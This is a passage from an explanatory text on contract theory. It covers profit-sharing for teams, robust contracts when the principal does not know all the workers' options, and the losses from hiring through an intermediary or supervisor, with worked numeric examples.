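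They also prove that it can never exceed 5 if contributions diminish, meaning that a worker adds no more to a large team than to a smaller part of it. The proof starts with the highest-welfare team among those whose shares add up to at most 1. In a smaller part of that team, each worker adds at least as much and so needs no larger share.

Suppose nobody needs more than half of the output. The principal puts workers into a first group, one at a time, until the next would bring the group's total share above a half. That worker forms a group of his own, and the rest form a third group, whose total share is below a half. If she hired only the first group or only the third, she would keep at least half of what it produced, and so at least half of its welfare. If she hired only the single worker, his pay would just cover his cost and she would keep all of the welfare. Because contributions diminish,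 the three groups' separate welfares add up to at least the whole team's. The team's welfare is therefore at most 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 times the most she could earn. If one worker needs more than half, she can separate him from the others, and the same reasoning gives 1 + 2 = 3.

This is reassuring about the principal's greed but not about shares themselves, because the comparison is only with the best welfare that shares adding up to 1 can produce. The first best may be much higher, and Aharoni and colleagues note that no fixed multiple of the principal's payoff bounds the welfare of teams whose shares would have to add up to far more than 1.

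The bound of 5 also fails when the members' work is complementary, so that each makes the others more productive. Suppose one worker alone would produce $10, two would produce $30, and working costs each of them $10. In a team of two, each adds $20 and so needs half of the output to cover the cost of working. One worker alone would need all of the $10. The principal earns nothing either way, although two workers would generate welfare of $10. With diminishing contributions, she can drop a worker and pay the others smaller shares, but here the remaining worker would need a larger share.

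Complementary work is not always bad for the principal. If one worker alone produced nothing, each worker's effort would add the whole $30, and each would need only a third of it to be willing to work. The principal would keep $10, which is all the welfare. But a worker who expected the other to shirk would shirk too, since his effort alone would achieve nothing. Calculations of this kind usually assume that the workers settle on the outcome the principal prefers.

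### Team pay when the members' options are unknown

A principal may not know everything her team could do. *Robust Incentives for Teams* (Dai and Toikka, 2017) extends Carroll's worst-case argument for linear contracts from a single agent to a team.

Suppose a company runs a contest that pays $10 to whichever of two salespeople sells more, or $5 each if they tie. Each may have a trick, such as taking credit for the other's orders, that takes no effort and beats anything an honest rival can do. Each gains by using the trick whether or not the other does, so both use it, neither sells anything, and they tie. The company pays $10 for no sales and would have done better to offer no pay.

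Dai and Toikka prove that a team's contract can guarantee the principal more than she would get by paying nothing only if all the members' pay rises and falls together in fixed proportions. A contract that lets one member gain from a change in results that costs another member money offers no such guarantee. Among contracts that meet the condition, one that gives each member a fixed share of the output guarantees her the most. This holds even if she can measure what each member did. The result is one explanation for why some partnerships share profits when they could reward each partner separately.

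Free riding makes a team's guarantee smaller than a single agent's. Suppose two partners have known actions that produce 100, at a cost of 16 to the first and 4 to the second, and they split the output equally. The first may also have an easier option that costs him nothing and lowers output by 32. He might take it, since he would lose 16 in pay and save 16 in effort. The second may likewise have a costless option that lowers output by a further 8. The partners can therefore be sure of only 60 net of effort costs, compared with 80 from the known actions. A sole owner who bore both costs would never give up more output than he saved in effort, so he could be sure of 80.

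In general, the guarantee is the output minus each member's cost divided by his share, as long as this is positive. It is highest when the shares are proportional to the square roots of the costs. Here those are 4 and 2, so the first partner should get two thirds and the second one third:

100 − 16/(2/3) − 4/(1/3) = 100 − 24 − 12 = 64.

Shares proportional to the costs themselves, 80% and 20%, would guarantee only 60, the same as an equal split.

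A principal who wants some of the output for herself does best to keep 40% and give the members 40% and 20%, which guarantees her 16. If one worker could do both jobs at a total cost of 20, she could give him about 45% and guarantee herself 30.6. The difference grows with the number of members. With ten people whose work costs 1 each, or 10 in total, a contract can guarantee a profit only if the team is known to produce more than 100. Dai and Toikka conclude that only sufficiently profitable teams are worth forming.

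Dai and Toikka's argument requires pay to depend on results alone. But the team members all know what they could do, so the principal might simply ask them. Dai and Toikka acknowledge that in one equilibrium everyone answers truthfully and her uncertainty disappears, and they leave open whether she could rely on it. The result therefore fits best where explaining the circumstances would take too long. Their example is airline cabin crews, whose members change often and whose problems vary with the aircraft, the passengers and the weather.

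Zuo considers a different uncertainty, in which members know their average output but not how much it will vary. Suppose two people produce 50 on average if both work and nothing if either doesn't, and working costs each of them 5. Their employer offers each a bonus of 20 if output reaches 60. If they produce either 0 or 100 when both work, the bonus is worth 10 on average to each and both should work. If they always produce 50, they never get the bonus and neither should work. A 20% share pays each of them 10 on average in both cases.

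Zuo proves that unless every member is paid a share of the output, with or without a fixed payment, doing nothing is the only choice that is best for every member whatever the odds of each level of output. The proof assumes that output is zero if any member does nothing, and that average output stays below the maximum even when everyone makes the greatest effort. Requiring effort to be best whatever the odds is very strict. Real workers form a view of the odds and act on it, so a bonus need not stop them from working. Shares don't guarantee work either, because when every member is essential, a member who expects another to do nothing has no reason to work under any contract.

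### An intermediary that takes a share

A principal may hire through an intermediary and never deal with the people who do the work. A company that needs a logo can post the job on a platform such as 99designs, which finds a designer, collects the company's payment and keeps part of it. In *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer*, Bai, Feng and colleagues (2025) study a principal who pays an intermediary a share of the reward and lets the intermediary hire a worker.

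In one example, a job is worth 4 to the principal if it succeeds, and it succeeds half the time, so an attempt is worth 2 on average. Either of two workers could do it. Each knows his own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Since neither worker's cost can exceed 1, hiring one of them is always worthwhile.

If the principal gives the intermediary a share α, the intermediary expects 2α from each attempt. Suppose there is only one worker, and the intermediary offers him a price p. He accepts if his cost is below p, which happens with probability p, so the intermediary's expected profit is p(2α − p). This is largest at p = α. A higher price would get the job done more often, but the intermediary would also pay more to a worker who would have accepted less. With two workers, the intermediary does best by hiring the one with the lower cost, provided that cost is below α, and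 paying him α or the other worker's cost, whichever is lower.

At a share of one half, the intermediary refuses every worker whose cost is above 0.5, although the principal would gladly hire him. The chance that both workers are above the limit is (1 − α)², so her payoff is

2(1 − α)(1 − (1 − α)²).

It is largest at a share of about 0.42. These are the average payoffs when she uses the intermediary and when she hires the cheaper worker directly:

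| Arrangement | Chance that someone does the job | Principal | Intermediary | Workers | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She hires directly and knows the costs | 100% | 1.67 | – | 0 | 1.67 |
| She hires directly without knowing the costs | 100% | 1.33 | – | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Intermediary with a 50% share | 75% | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.17 | 1.33 |
| Intermediary with a 42% share | 67% | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 1.21 |

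The intermediary earns 0.31, but the principal loses 0.56 compared with hiring directly. Much of the difference is lost because the job isn't done a third of the time.

Economists call this double marginalization. They first studied it in supply chains, where a manufacturer adds a margin to its cost and a retailer adds another to the wholesale price, so customers buy less than would be best even for the two firms together. Here, the principal's margin means that a job worth 2 is worth only 0.85 to the intermediary, which then takes its own margin by refusing to pay more than half of that. Each sets its margin without considering how much the other loses as a result.

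Selling the job to the intermediary for a fixed fee of 1.33 would avoid the loss, but limited liability rules that out. Competition among workers reduces the loss. When costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the formula extends to any number of workers, and the principal's loss compared with hiring directly falls from 42% with two workers to 21% with ten and about 5% with a hundred. With many workers, the intermediary can nearly always find one with a low cost, so a small share is enough. Bai and colleagues prove that the loss disappears in large markets for a broad class of cost distributions, but not all. A principal who would struggle to find even two workers by herself may reasonably accept the intermediary's terms.

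A plain share is the best contract in this model, even when the job has many possible results, provided the chance of each result is the same for every worker. The intermediary's hiring then depends only on how much it expects to receive, so the principal can replace any other contract with a share that pays the same on average.

### Passing the guarantee down a chain

That argument requires the principal to know how likely each result is. Carroll's guarantee is for a principal who knows only some of the possible actions. In *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, Walton and Carroll (2022) study the case where this principal pays a supervisor, who in turn pays the worker. They find that whether the guarantee still holds depends on what the supervisor knows.

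A share is still the principal's best contract if the supervisor knows everything the worker could do, or if the supervisor may know more than the principal but suspects that the worker has other options too. A share may not be the best contract if the supervisor knows exactly what the principal knows and also plans for the worst case.

In one example, the principal and the supervisor both know that the worker can produce 75 at a cost of 32, or 105 at a cost of 50. The principal's best choice is to give the supervisor a two-thirds share. The supervisor would then receive 50 from the first action or 70 from the second, and gets the better guarantee by aiming for the first and passing on 80% of every payment. The worker would earn 40 − 32 = 8 from the first action. He might also have a free action that produces only 15 and earns him the same 8. The principal would then keep a third of 15, so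 her guarantee is 5.

Suppose the principal pays the supervisor 70 for an output of 105 and nothing for any other. The supervisor then has to aim for the second action and passes on about 85% of the payment, or 59.2, to the worker. The worker would earn 9.2 from that action, so he would choose a free action instead only if it produced 105 at least 15.5% of the time. The principal keeps 35 whenever the output is 105, so she is guaranteed about 5.42 on average.

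Refusing to pay for an output of 75 helps the principal because it makes the supervisor offer the worker a stronger incentive. It would not protect her if the supervisor might know of other actions, such as one that occasionally produces 105 and otherwise nothing, because the supervisor could aim for one of those instead. She needs to be sure that the supervisor knows no more than she does, which is unlikely when the supervisor is the one who deals with the worker.

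The form of the contract also matters much less here than having to hire the worker through a supervisor. If she could hire the worker directly, a share of about 69% would guarantee her 10.1, roughly twice what she gets from either contract with the supervisor.
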